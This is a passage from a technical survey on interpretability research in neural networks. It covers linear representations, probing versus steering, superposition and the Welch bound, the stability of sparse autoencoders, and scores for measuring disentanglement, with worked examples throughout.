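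Park defended the result on hierarchies in a reply on the forum LessWrong. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so using the same words to estimate both vectors can produce orthogonality even after shuffling the unembeddings. When Park estimated the vectors from separate sets of words, the orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled unembeddings but remained for the real ones. This is good evidence that the model learns the hierarchical structure. It is not evidence that the model learns the near-orthogonality of unrelated concepts, which we would expect by chance in high dimensions. High dimensions also don't easily explain the alignment between word pairs, since a random pair would not align with the average of the others.

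The average overlap between unrelated concepts can be lower in a larger model even if that model hasn't learned to separate any concepts, because random directions are closer to orthogonal in higher dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B and would be 0.011 for four times as many.

### Why a readable concept can still be entangled

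Linear probes are the most common evidence for the hypothesis, but even perfect probes do not show that concepts are disentangled. The earlier model represents sentiment along (1, 0) and formality along (0.8, 0.6). If its two coordinates are r₁ and r₂, then sentiment is exactly r₁ − (4/3)r₂ and formality is exactly (5/3)r₂, so both concepts have perfect linear probes.

Now suppose a researcher steers with the sentiment probe's own vector, (1, −1.33). A formal complaint is at (−0.2, 0.6). Adding 0.72 times the probe vector moves it to (0.52, −0.36). Its sentiment rises from −1 to 1, as intended, but its formality falls from 1 to −0.6. Before the change, "regards" was about 7 times as likely as "lol" in the model's output, and afterwards "lol" is about 3 times as likely as "regards".

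Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that probes and steering vectors behave differently under a change of basis, so it is a mistake to treat a probe as a steering vector. When an invertible matrix A multiplies the representation, it also multiplies the steering vectors, but probes, like the unembeddings, must be multiplied by (Aᵀ)⁻¹. They prove that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors works consistently under all such changes, so converting between them requires an inner product.

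Adding (2, 0) is better in this example because it changes only the sentiment. More generally, if several exact probes are linearly independent, some vector changes one probe's reading without changing the others. But this controls only the probes' readings, and later layers may compute formality from other parts of the representation, as in the first section. Mueller and colleagues found that steering a single feature often changed several concepts. They checked the accuracy of their probes and attributed the side effects to the steered features rather than to the probes.

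A concept can even become easier to read from a model and more entangled at the same time. Suppose a small model does not represent whether a statement is true, so a probe for truth is only 50% accurate. A larger model represents truth along a direction that overlaps with the direction for formality. A probe is now 100% accurate, but steering along its direction also changes formality. Early work on truth directions, which separate true statements from false ones in a model's representations, reported clearer linear structure in larger models. This shows that truth is easier to read in larger models, but not that it is more separate from other concepts.

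### What else can raise a probe's accuracy

Widening a representation can improve a linear probe's accuracy even if the network has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden factors through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network. Linear probes recovered both factors almost perfectly once the network had about 100 hidden units. A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

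They propose also predicting in the reverse direction, from the factors to the representation. In networks with 1,024 hidden units, probes could read the factors almost perfectly whether or not the network had been trained, but the reverse test gave different results:

| Network | Variance in the representation that the factors explain linearly |
|---|---|
| Untrained | about 20% |
| Trained to output the factors | 78% |
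| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 99% |

Six pretrained image models had more linear structure than a random network but were far from the ideal, in which the factors account for most of the representation. Measuring the factors' share of the representation is a useful complement to probing, but it does not solve the problem of comparing models, because stretching the representation along the factor directions and adjusting the next layer to compensate would raise that share without changing any output.

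A probe for language can also succeed by memorising which words belong to which class. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with control tasks, where they give each word a random label and see whether the probe can learn those labels too. A study of scale would need both such a control and an untrained network of the same width at every model size.

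A probe that detects the right concept may still find information the model does not use. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates three tests. Weak decodability means a probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Strong decodability means it still works, without retraining, when researchers alter the inputs that determine the concept. Steerability means that moving the representation along the probe's vector produces the behaviour appropriate to the altered input. Only steerability concerns whether the model uses the information, and that test must be extended to other concepts before it can show disentanglement.

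### Circles, regions and context

Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in three other language models. They distinguish a strong hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, that some features are. The circles and spirals are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

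Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A linear probe can pick out each day, because the inner product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. But moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't do. Adding Tuesday minus Monday turns Monday into Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday gives a vector whose direction is still closest to Thursday's. The example therefore satisfies the claim about reading for each day but not the claim about steering for "the next day".

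Yao and colleagues reply that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. The circle lies in a plane, and an invertible linear map turns a plane into another plane, so days that share a plane in one model also share one in any equivalent model. This is a reasonable way to extend the hypothesis, but testing whether days are separate from other concepts would then require comparing whole planes, because a cosine between two vectors could miss most of the overlap.

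Another approach describes the region that a concept occupies. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits each concept with a cone around its average direction, limited to a range of vector lengths. New examples of a concept fell inside its region about 94% of the time, but examples of other concepts often did too. On a score where 0.5 means no separation, concepts defined by particular words averaged 0.79 in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and concepts defined by human annotations averaged 0.57. Visual concepts were close to 0.5 in most of the models tested. Concepts with low scores may still be separable, because each cone had to be wide enough to include every example used to fit it, and a linear classifier may separate points whose cones overlap.

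A concept's representation also changes with context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares the representations of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with those in prompts about, for example, sensory properties or feelings. Across 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the leading direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in the shifts between prompts. A single direction would describe all the shifts if changing the prompt added the same vector to every word. Abstract words tended to shift in more varied directions than concrete ones.

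Hu and colleagues still regard a single steering vector as a useful approximation, although it leaves out structure that depends on the word. Their result is less damaging to the claims of Park and colleagues because those claims concern changes to one concept at a time, whereas asking about feelings instead of sensory properties changes many concepts at once, and differently for "hammer" and "grief". But the result means that a direction estimated in one kind of context may not apply in another.

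### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a specified model, layer, concept and data set. Researchers should also state whether the claim is that a model forms a representation, which a probe can test, or that it uses one, which requires an intervention to test. The result can depend on the choice of concept. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

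Yao and colleagues add that anyone making the claim should specify which changes of representation leave it true. A transformer's attention layers, for example, use inner products between queries and keys to decide which earlier tokens to draw on. Multiplying the query vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting the key vectors to compensate doesn't affect the output, but it can change the angles between concept directions among the queries or among the keys. Those angles are therefore properties of one choice of parameters, not of the function the model computes.

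The theory and most of the evidence concern different layers of the network. Park and colleagues' theorems and the causal inner product apply only to the final layer, but probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues describe the reason for this as an open problem.

Training data may partly explain when linear structure appears. According to Lee and colleagues, a study of the models GPT-J and OLMo found linear relations between entities that often occurred together in training, such as countries and their capitals, but not between those that seldom did, such as companies and their chief executives. This correlation could have other causes, but if frequency is responsible, a larger training set could make more relations linear even without more parameters. A study of scale would therefore have to vary training set size and parameter count separately.

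## Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

A language model presumably represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, since its vocabulary alone can contain 50,000 tokens. If so, some concept directions must overlap at every model size. According to the superposition hypothesis, this overlap does little harm because any one text involves only a few of the concepts. Whether a larger model separates its concepts better depends on how much the directions overlap, how many concepts the model represents and how many are active at once, all of which can change with size.

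### The toy model

The standard account comes from Elhage and colleagues, who trained small networks on artificial data so that they knew the true concepts. Each input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, which they call features (the usual word for concepts in this literature). A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstructs them:

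h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network learns the m most important features, gives them directions at right angles and ignores the rest. The loss of this linear version is roughly

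Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the increase in the second sum always cancels any benefit from representing more than m features.

A ReLU reduces the error from interference. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the network's output for feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ). A negative overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ then causes no error, and a slightly negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps. Interference causes most error when several features are active together, which happens less often the sparser they are.

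### When a feature gets its own dimension

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can represent the first feature alone, with W = (1, 0), the second alone, with W = (0, 1), or both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance I.

A network that drops the second feature does best by always outputting that feature's mean, p/2. The expected loss is then I times its variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). With opposite directions and no biases, h = x₁ − x₂, so the reconstruction is perfect whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, each reconstruction is too low by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

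For two equally important features that are each active 10% of the time, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.003, and dropping one feature gives a loss of 0.031. If both are always active, the loss is 0.33 with sharing and 0.08 with one feature dropped. The losses are equal when each feature is active with probability p = 4/7. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives the lower loss only when p is below 0.16, and above that the network does better to drop the second feature. If the second feature is ten times as important, the threshold is again 0.16, but above it the network drops the first feature and uses the dimension for the second.

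Elhage and colleagues compared a calculation of this kind with trained networks, ten for each combination of sparsity and importance. The networks showed the same three outcomes, with abrupt transitions between them. When a network had two dimensions for five features of different importance, and the features were always active, it represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five in a pentagon.

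To measure how much of a dimension a feature has, they divide its squared length by the total squared projection of all features onto its direction:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The result is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/5 for each corner of a regular pentagon and 0 for a dropped feature.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated these experiments with 20 dimensions and up to 160 features, and found two ways to misread the results. One is to take a low Dᵢ as a sign that the network has dropped a feature. With 160 features at 99% sparsity, every direction was longer than 1, but Dᵢ was only about 0.08 for every feature because each overlapped slightly with very many others.

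The other problem was insufficient training. A model with 20 dimensions can represent 20 features without superposition, but at 99% sparsity about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps none did, because rare features take longer to learn. If real networks behave the same way, longer training could reduce overlap without changing the model's size.

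### How overlap depends on width

Suppose each concept's direction is a random unit vector in d dimensions. As the previous section noted, the cosine between two such vectors is typically about 1/√d, so its mean square is 1/d. We read a concept by taking the inner product with its direction. If k other concepts are active, each with strength 1, the interference is the sum of k cosines. These cosines are independent and average zero, so the variance of the interference is k/d.

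The table applies this formula to a model that represents 100,000 concepts. The last column gives the number of absent concepts whose reading would exceed 0.5 in a typical text, making them false positives under a simple threshold.

| Dimensions | Other active concepts | Mean squared cosine | Variance of interference | Typical error | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.22 | about 1,300 |
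| 4,000 | 50 | 0.00025 | 0.0125 | 0.11 | fewer than 1 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.00025 | 0.05 | 0.22 | about 1,300 |

Quadrupling the width nearly eliminates the false detections if the number of active concepts stays at 50. If that number also quadruples, there is no improvement, because total interference stays the same even though each pair of directions overlaps less.

The toy model gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Elhage and colleagues found that when features are equally important and equally sparse, and far outnumber the dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns. The average number of learned features active in an input then doubles too, so k/d stays the same. To find out whether the second or third row better describes a larger language model, we would have to count the concepts active in typical texts, which we can't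 do from the cosines between directions.

Training could in principle find better directions than random ones, but the Welch bound limits the improvement. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with n at least d, the largest cosine (ignoring its sign) is at least

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))].

With 100,000 concepts, this limit is 0.0315 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.0155 in 4,000. The expression under the square root is also a lower limit on the mean squared cosine, which in 1,000 dimensions is 0.00099, compared with 0.001 for random directions. So once concepts greatly outnumber dimensions, learning cannot bring the mean squared cosine noticeably below its chance level.

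Training can still affect which concepts overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that features that occurred together tended to get orthogonal directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. In one network with two sets of ten features and ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal. The average overlap across all pairs of features would exaggerate the interference in such a network, because most of the overlap is between features that are never active together.

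The calculation also assumes that interference is always an error. When the toy networks lack room to make correlated features orthogonal, they place them side by side. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that this overlap can improve the reconstruction. For example, if fur and ears usually appear together in pictures, a network that detects fur is usually right to raise its estimate for ears. The effect was strongest in networks with few dimensions and with weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. A wider network might therefore separate correlated features more because it relies less on this overlap, an effect that the calculation for random directions would not predict.

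### Superposition and the fall in loss

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that overlap between directions helps explain why wider language models have lower loss. They trained a version of the toy model with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Feature i was active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made the frequencies more uneven. They adjusted the weight decay to control how many features the network represented.

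In weak superposition, the network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions, starting with the most frequent, and ignores the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. When α is greater than 1, the loss falls with width m as 1/m^(α−1), so quadrupling the width halves the loss if α = 1.5.

In strong superposition, the network represents nearly all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. When feature j is active, it causes a squared error of about (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² in the reading of feature i. This error averages about 1/m, where m is the width, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. The loss fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven, probably because the most frequent features had much smaller overlaps than the others. The directions of important features overlapped more evenly than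 random directions, in an arrangement close to the one that attains the Welch bound.

Interference falls with width in these experiments because the researchers kept the average number of active features at one per input, and a network in strong superposition represents nearly all the features at any width. This corresponds to the second row of the table above, where a larger model represents the same concepts with less overlap. This result would not apply if larger models used their extra dimensions to represent more concepts.

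Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its unembedding as the feature's direction. The mean squared cosine between unembeddings was roughly 1/m. After they subtracted a part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the remaining loss fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). A similar calculation from published Chinchilla results gave an exponent of −0.88.

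The agreement between these exponents and the predicted −1 supports the theory, but other explanations are possible. Wider models are usually also deeper, and the paper acknowledges that the loss due to processing in the layers might fall at a similar rate. The measured cosines provide little evidence about disentanglement. Random directions also have a mean squared cosine of 1/m, so the unembeddings overlap about as much as chance predicts at every width. The cosines also depend on the matrix A, which next-token predictions leave undetermined. In addition, the vocabulary fixes the number of tokens, while the number of more abstract concepts could grow with the model.

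### How many concepts can a model read back?

The calculations so far use the same direction to represent a concept and to read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, allow a separate probe for each concept, like the corrected reader for sentiment in the first section. If concept j moves the representation along aⱼ and the probe for concept i is bᵢ, the interference of j with i is bᵢ·aⱼ. The directions aⱼ can then be strongly correlated with one another, and so can the probes, as long as each probe is nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other concepts.

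Their main result gives the width a model needs to represent m concepts, of which any k may be active. If the concepts can be read nonlinearly, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Up to constant factors, linear probes need a width of at least (k²/log k) log(m/k), and k² log m is enough. For 100,000 concepts with 50 active, k log(m/k) is about 380 and k² log m is about 29,000. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each linear probe does not help much.

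The square appears because this guarantee must cover the worst case, in which all the overlaps shift a reading in the same direction. If every cosine is as small as the Welch bound allows, the worst possible interference is 50 × 0.0315 = 1.6 with 50 active concepts in 1,000 dimensions, and 200 × 0.0155 = 3.1 with 200 active concepts in 4,000 dimensions. The worst-case interference nearly doubles, although the variance for random directions was the same in both cases.

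A nonlinear method can look for the smallest set of concepts that explains the representation. Write the representation as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the concept directions, scaled to length 1, and z is a code that gives the strength of each concept. Let μ be the largest cosine between two different columns, ignoring its sign. A classical result on sparse coding states that if z has k nonzero entries and

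k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then no other code with at most k nonzero entries produces x.

To prove this, suppose two such codes produce the same x, and let w be their difference. Then Dw = 0, and w has at most 2k nonzero entries. Taking the inner product of Dw with column i shows that wᵢ equals minus the sum of the other entries, each multiplied by the cosine between its column and column i. Let T be the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Then |wᵢ| ≤ μ(T − |wᵢ|), and adding these inequalities over the nonzero entries gives T ≤ μ(2k − 1)T. If the codes differ, T is positive, so dividing by it gives k ≥ (1 + 1/μ)/2, which contradicts the condition.

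For 100,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions, the smallest possible value of μ is 0.0315, and the condition then allows at most 16 active concepts. In 4,000 dimensions the limit is 32, so quadrupling the width only doubles it. If the 100,000 directions are random, the most similar pair in 1,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.2, and the guarantee covers only two or three active concepts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and most codes can be unique even when a few combinations are not.

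### A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes

In a real network, we know neither the directions nor the codes. Sparse autoencoders are trained to learn both from the activations, so independent runs might disagree on either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves in Theorem 3.2 that agreement on the dictionary of directions does not guarantee agreement on the codes. The proof constructs a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different concepts on some inputs.

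In a two-dimensional example of the construction, the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also, apart from rounding, 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes use two concepts and reconstruct the vector exactly, so two autoencoders with this same dictionary could give completely different accounts of the same text. The theorem shows that comparing dictionaries would not reveal this disagreement, but it does not show that real autoencoders learn such dictionaries.

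Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, rules out this kind of ambiguity with the restricted isometry property. The property requires that

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, so that any small group of directions is nearly orthogonal. Checking every group is infeasible for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the inequality only for groups that combine the active concepts of two observed inputs, which they call an approximate restricted isometry property.

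They prove that if two autoencoders satisfy this condition and reconstruct the data well, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same except for order and sign. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The data must also be varied enough. For example, each concept must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share. This requirement closely resembles the condition on pairs of observations in the section on added assumptions. While checking the proof by computer, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and corrected it.

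The paper also tests three changes to a standard TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest activations for each input. The first allows negative activations, the second adds a penalty that encourages the approximate isometry property, and the third replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The researchers trained each version with several seeds, using 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched directions, and code agreement is the number of concepts active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

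| Data | Version | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | Standard TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic, random directions | All three changes | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative activations and penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
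| Pythia-160M | All three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full method almost completely solves the synthetic problem. On the language model, it gives the best reconstruction but the least agreement between runs, and simply allowing negative activations gives the most stable results. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining difficulty lies mainly in optimisation. Alternatively, a language model's activations may not be exact sums of a few directions, in which case a more flexible encoder could approximate them in several ways.

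### Do different runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run. Such a match is very unlikely by chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on part of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Those with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other.

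Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the agreement, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders that encourage sparsity with a penalty instead of a TopK rule were more stable, and earlier studies of such autoencoders with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features in common. The difference between Llama and Pythia doesn't show that concepts are harder to identify in larger models, because the larger model also had a larger dictionary.

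Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on a middle layer of GPT-2. By a looser criterion that compared only decoder vectors, a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

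Together, the unstable features occupied similar subspaces in different runs, so they were not just noise. This suggests that the runs often found the same region of the representation but divided it into features differently, much as one plane can be described with different axes. But the subspaces were large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, so their similarity provides little evidence about individual concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from features that reappeared across runs, and these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the original autoencoders did.

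Feature stability depends heavily on the number of features active per input. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per input, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. A comparison of model sizes could therefore show a spurious trend if it used a different number of active features for each model. The paper also reports that statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable, with an AUC of 0.87. As with the agreement between language models discussed earlier, a feature that appears in every run may still mix several concepts.

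### Tests against known features

Synthetic data let researchers check whether an autoencoder finds the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the TopK version recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent.

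When all features were equally frequent, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions. With so many random directions in 100 dimensions, the uniqueness condition guarantees unique codes only when a single feature is active, so recovery can succeed where the worst-case guarantee does not apply. The other three types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the same data but almost completely failed to recover the directions, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

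Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the failure mathematically for a simplified autoencoder without biases. They prove that it recovers the true features as sparsity approaches 100%, provided that no two directions have a positive overlap. With less sparsity, it can underestimate features or miss them. In one of their examples, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and true values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Multiplied by these values, the directions add up to (0.5, 0.2), from which the autoencoder infers values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

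The true values and the inferred ones produce exactly the same vector, so no method could tell them apart without further information, and the error is not really due to the autoencoder. The later layers of the network could not tell them apart either if this vector were all they received. It is therefore questionable whether the network still represents the two opposite features separately when both are active. This example shows a limit on what the representation contains, whereas the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues also show that autoencoders can fail to find directions that another autoencoder could recover from the same data.

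An autoencoder can find a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature. Bal trained autoencoders on a toy network that represented 22 features well in 8 dimensions. The usual test counts a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction has a cosine of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign. The matching unit never activated when the feature was present for 2 of the 22 recovered features in a well-trained autoencoder, and for 17 of 22 in a degraded one. One cause is that two features pointing in opposite directions can match the same dictionary direction, but its unit can only have positive activations, so it responds to just one of them.

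A small check on GPT-2 found the same problem in one of seven matched concepts, a sample too small to estimate how common the problem is. In some of the toy cases, changing the unit's value still steered the silent feature, so the cosine test, detection and intervention can give different results for the same unit.

### Random baselines on real models

There is no list of true features for real language models, so researchers usually judge autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, how easy their features are to describe, and how well individual features predict or edit a concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder needs learned features to score well on these measures. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One baseline fixed the decoder directions, another fixed the encoder vectors, and a third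 let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

The baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing one attribute of a fact without changing others (0.73 against 0.72). With tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept. High scores on these tests therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found the directions a model uses.

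The most successful baseline was not entirely random, so the comparison is less damaging than it may appear. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable freedom to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With fixed decoder directions, the explained variance fell from 85% to 58%, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Learning the directions clearly helps, but much less than the headline scores suggest. Because a larger dictionary provides more chances for an accidental match, using sparse autoencoders to compare separation across model sizes requires a random baseline for each model, with the same number of features and sparsity as the trained autoencoder.

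## Measuring entanglement from activations and labels

Researchers can score how separately a network represents a set of concepts using its activations on a set of inputs and labels for the concepts in each input. Most of these scores come from work on small image models, where the true factors were known. They measure different kinds of entanglement, and many change when concepts are correlated or the network is wider, even if each concept is as separate as before. None of them can detect side effects of intervening on the network.

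### The main scores

Suppose a representation has m units r₁, …, r_m and the labels cover d concepts z₁, …, z_d. A unit can be any single number, such as the activation of a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature.

The mutual information gap (MIG) uses I(rᵢ; zⱼ), the number of bits that unit i reveals about concept j. For each concept, it takes the difference between the most informative unit and the second most informative, and divides by the concept's entropy H(zⱼ):

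MIG = (1/d) Σⱼ [I(r_first; zⱼ) − I(r_second; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ).

DCI is a set of three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A probe learns to predict each concept from all the units, which gives a table of importances Rᵢⱼ for unit i in predicting concept j. Dividing a unit's row by its total gives a set of shares pᵢ, and the unit's disentanglement is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d.

Dᵢ is 1 if the unit matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to columns, with log m in place of log d, so it is high when each concept depends on a single unit. Informativeness is the probe's accuracy. The three scores correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness from the first section.

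The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each concept with a different unit and averages the correlations, ignoring their signs, for the best possible pairing π:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, r_π(j))|.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports MCC with both ordinary and rank correlations. Shifting or rescaling a unit does not change the ordinary correlations, and applying any increasing transformation to it does not change the rank correlations.

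MIG, DCI and MCC all concern mixed coordinates, or shared neurons if the units are neurons. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead measures statistical dependence between two sets of activations X and Y, such as the parts of a representation assigned to sentiment and to formality. In its linear form it is ‖C‖², the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in X and every unit in Y. Versions with a nonlinear kernel can also detect dependence that covariances miss. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) rescales HSIC to lie between 0 and 1:

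CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖Σ_X‖ ‖Σ_Y‖),

where Σ_X and Σ_Y contain the covariances within each set. The independence score that Madsen and colleagues report, which a later section examines, also concerns statistical dependence.

Measuring geometric overlap requires a different kind of score. For their cone-shaped regions, Tang and colleagues use ρ₊/(ρ₊ + ρ₋), where ρ₊ is the fraction of a concept's new examples that fall inside its region and ρ₋ is the fraction of other examples that do. They do not report this score for the larger of their two text models. The smaller of two CLIP image encoders averaged 0.55 and the larger 0.53, a difference much smaller than the variation between concepts.

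### One representation, several answers

Let z₁ be sentiment and z₂ formality, each 1 or −1, with all four kinds of review equally common. Suppose the two units are r₁ = z₁ + z₂ and r₂ = z₂. Half of all reviews give r₁ = 0, which leaves the sentiment undecided, and the other half reveal it, so r₁ carries half a bit about sentiment. The full table of mutual information, in bits, is:

| | Sentiment | Formality |
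|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 |

The gap is 0.5 − 0 for sentiment and 1 − 0.5 for formality, so MIG is 0.5. If we use the same table as the importances for DCI, the disentanglement score is 0 for r₁ and 1 for r₂. Each unit has half the total importance, so the overall disentanglement score is 0.5. Completeness is only 0.31, because formality is spread over both units. MCC is 0.85, the average of 0.71 for sentiment with r₁ and 1 for formality with r₂. Informativeness is 1, since z₁ = r₁ − r₂.

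The importances could instead come from a linear regression, after scaling the units to equal variance. The regression predicts sentiment with a coefficient of 1.41 on r₁ and −1 on r₂, and predicts formality from r₂ alone. The disentanglement score falls slightly, to 0.41, but the mixed unit is now r₂, not r₁ as it was with mutual information, because the regression uses r₂ to cancel the formality in r₁. Both results are reasonable, so a DCI score means little unless the reader knows which method produced the importances.

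MIG can also miss entanglement when one unit encodes both concepts. If r₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and r₂ is always 0, r₁ has a different value for each of the four kinds of review, so it determines both concepts. Because r₂ contains no information about either concept, MIG is a perfect 1, while DCI disentanglement is 0.

### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues compared seven scores on the more than 14,000 image models described earlier. On dSprites, a data set of simple shapes, and two of its variants, the scores mostly ranked the models similarly. The exceptions were Modularity and, in part, a score based on interventions on the factors. The scores agreed only mildly on the other data sets. MIG and DCI disentanglement were one of the most closely related pairs, but they could still rank two models in opposite orders. One model scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while another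 scored 0.33 and 0.94. On visual inspection, the two models separated the factors about equally well.

The scores disagree partly because they are defined differently. When Locatello and colleagues calculated several scores from the same table of importances, MIG agreed closely with DCI completeness and less well with DCI disentanglement. This fits the limitation described above, that MIG measures whether a concept is spread over several units but not whether a unit encodes several concepts.

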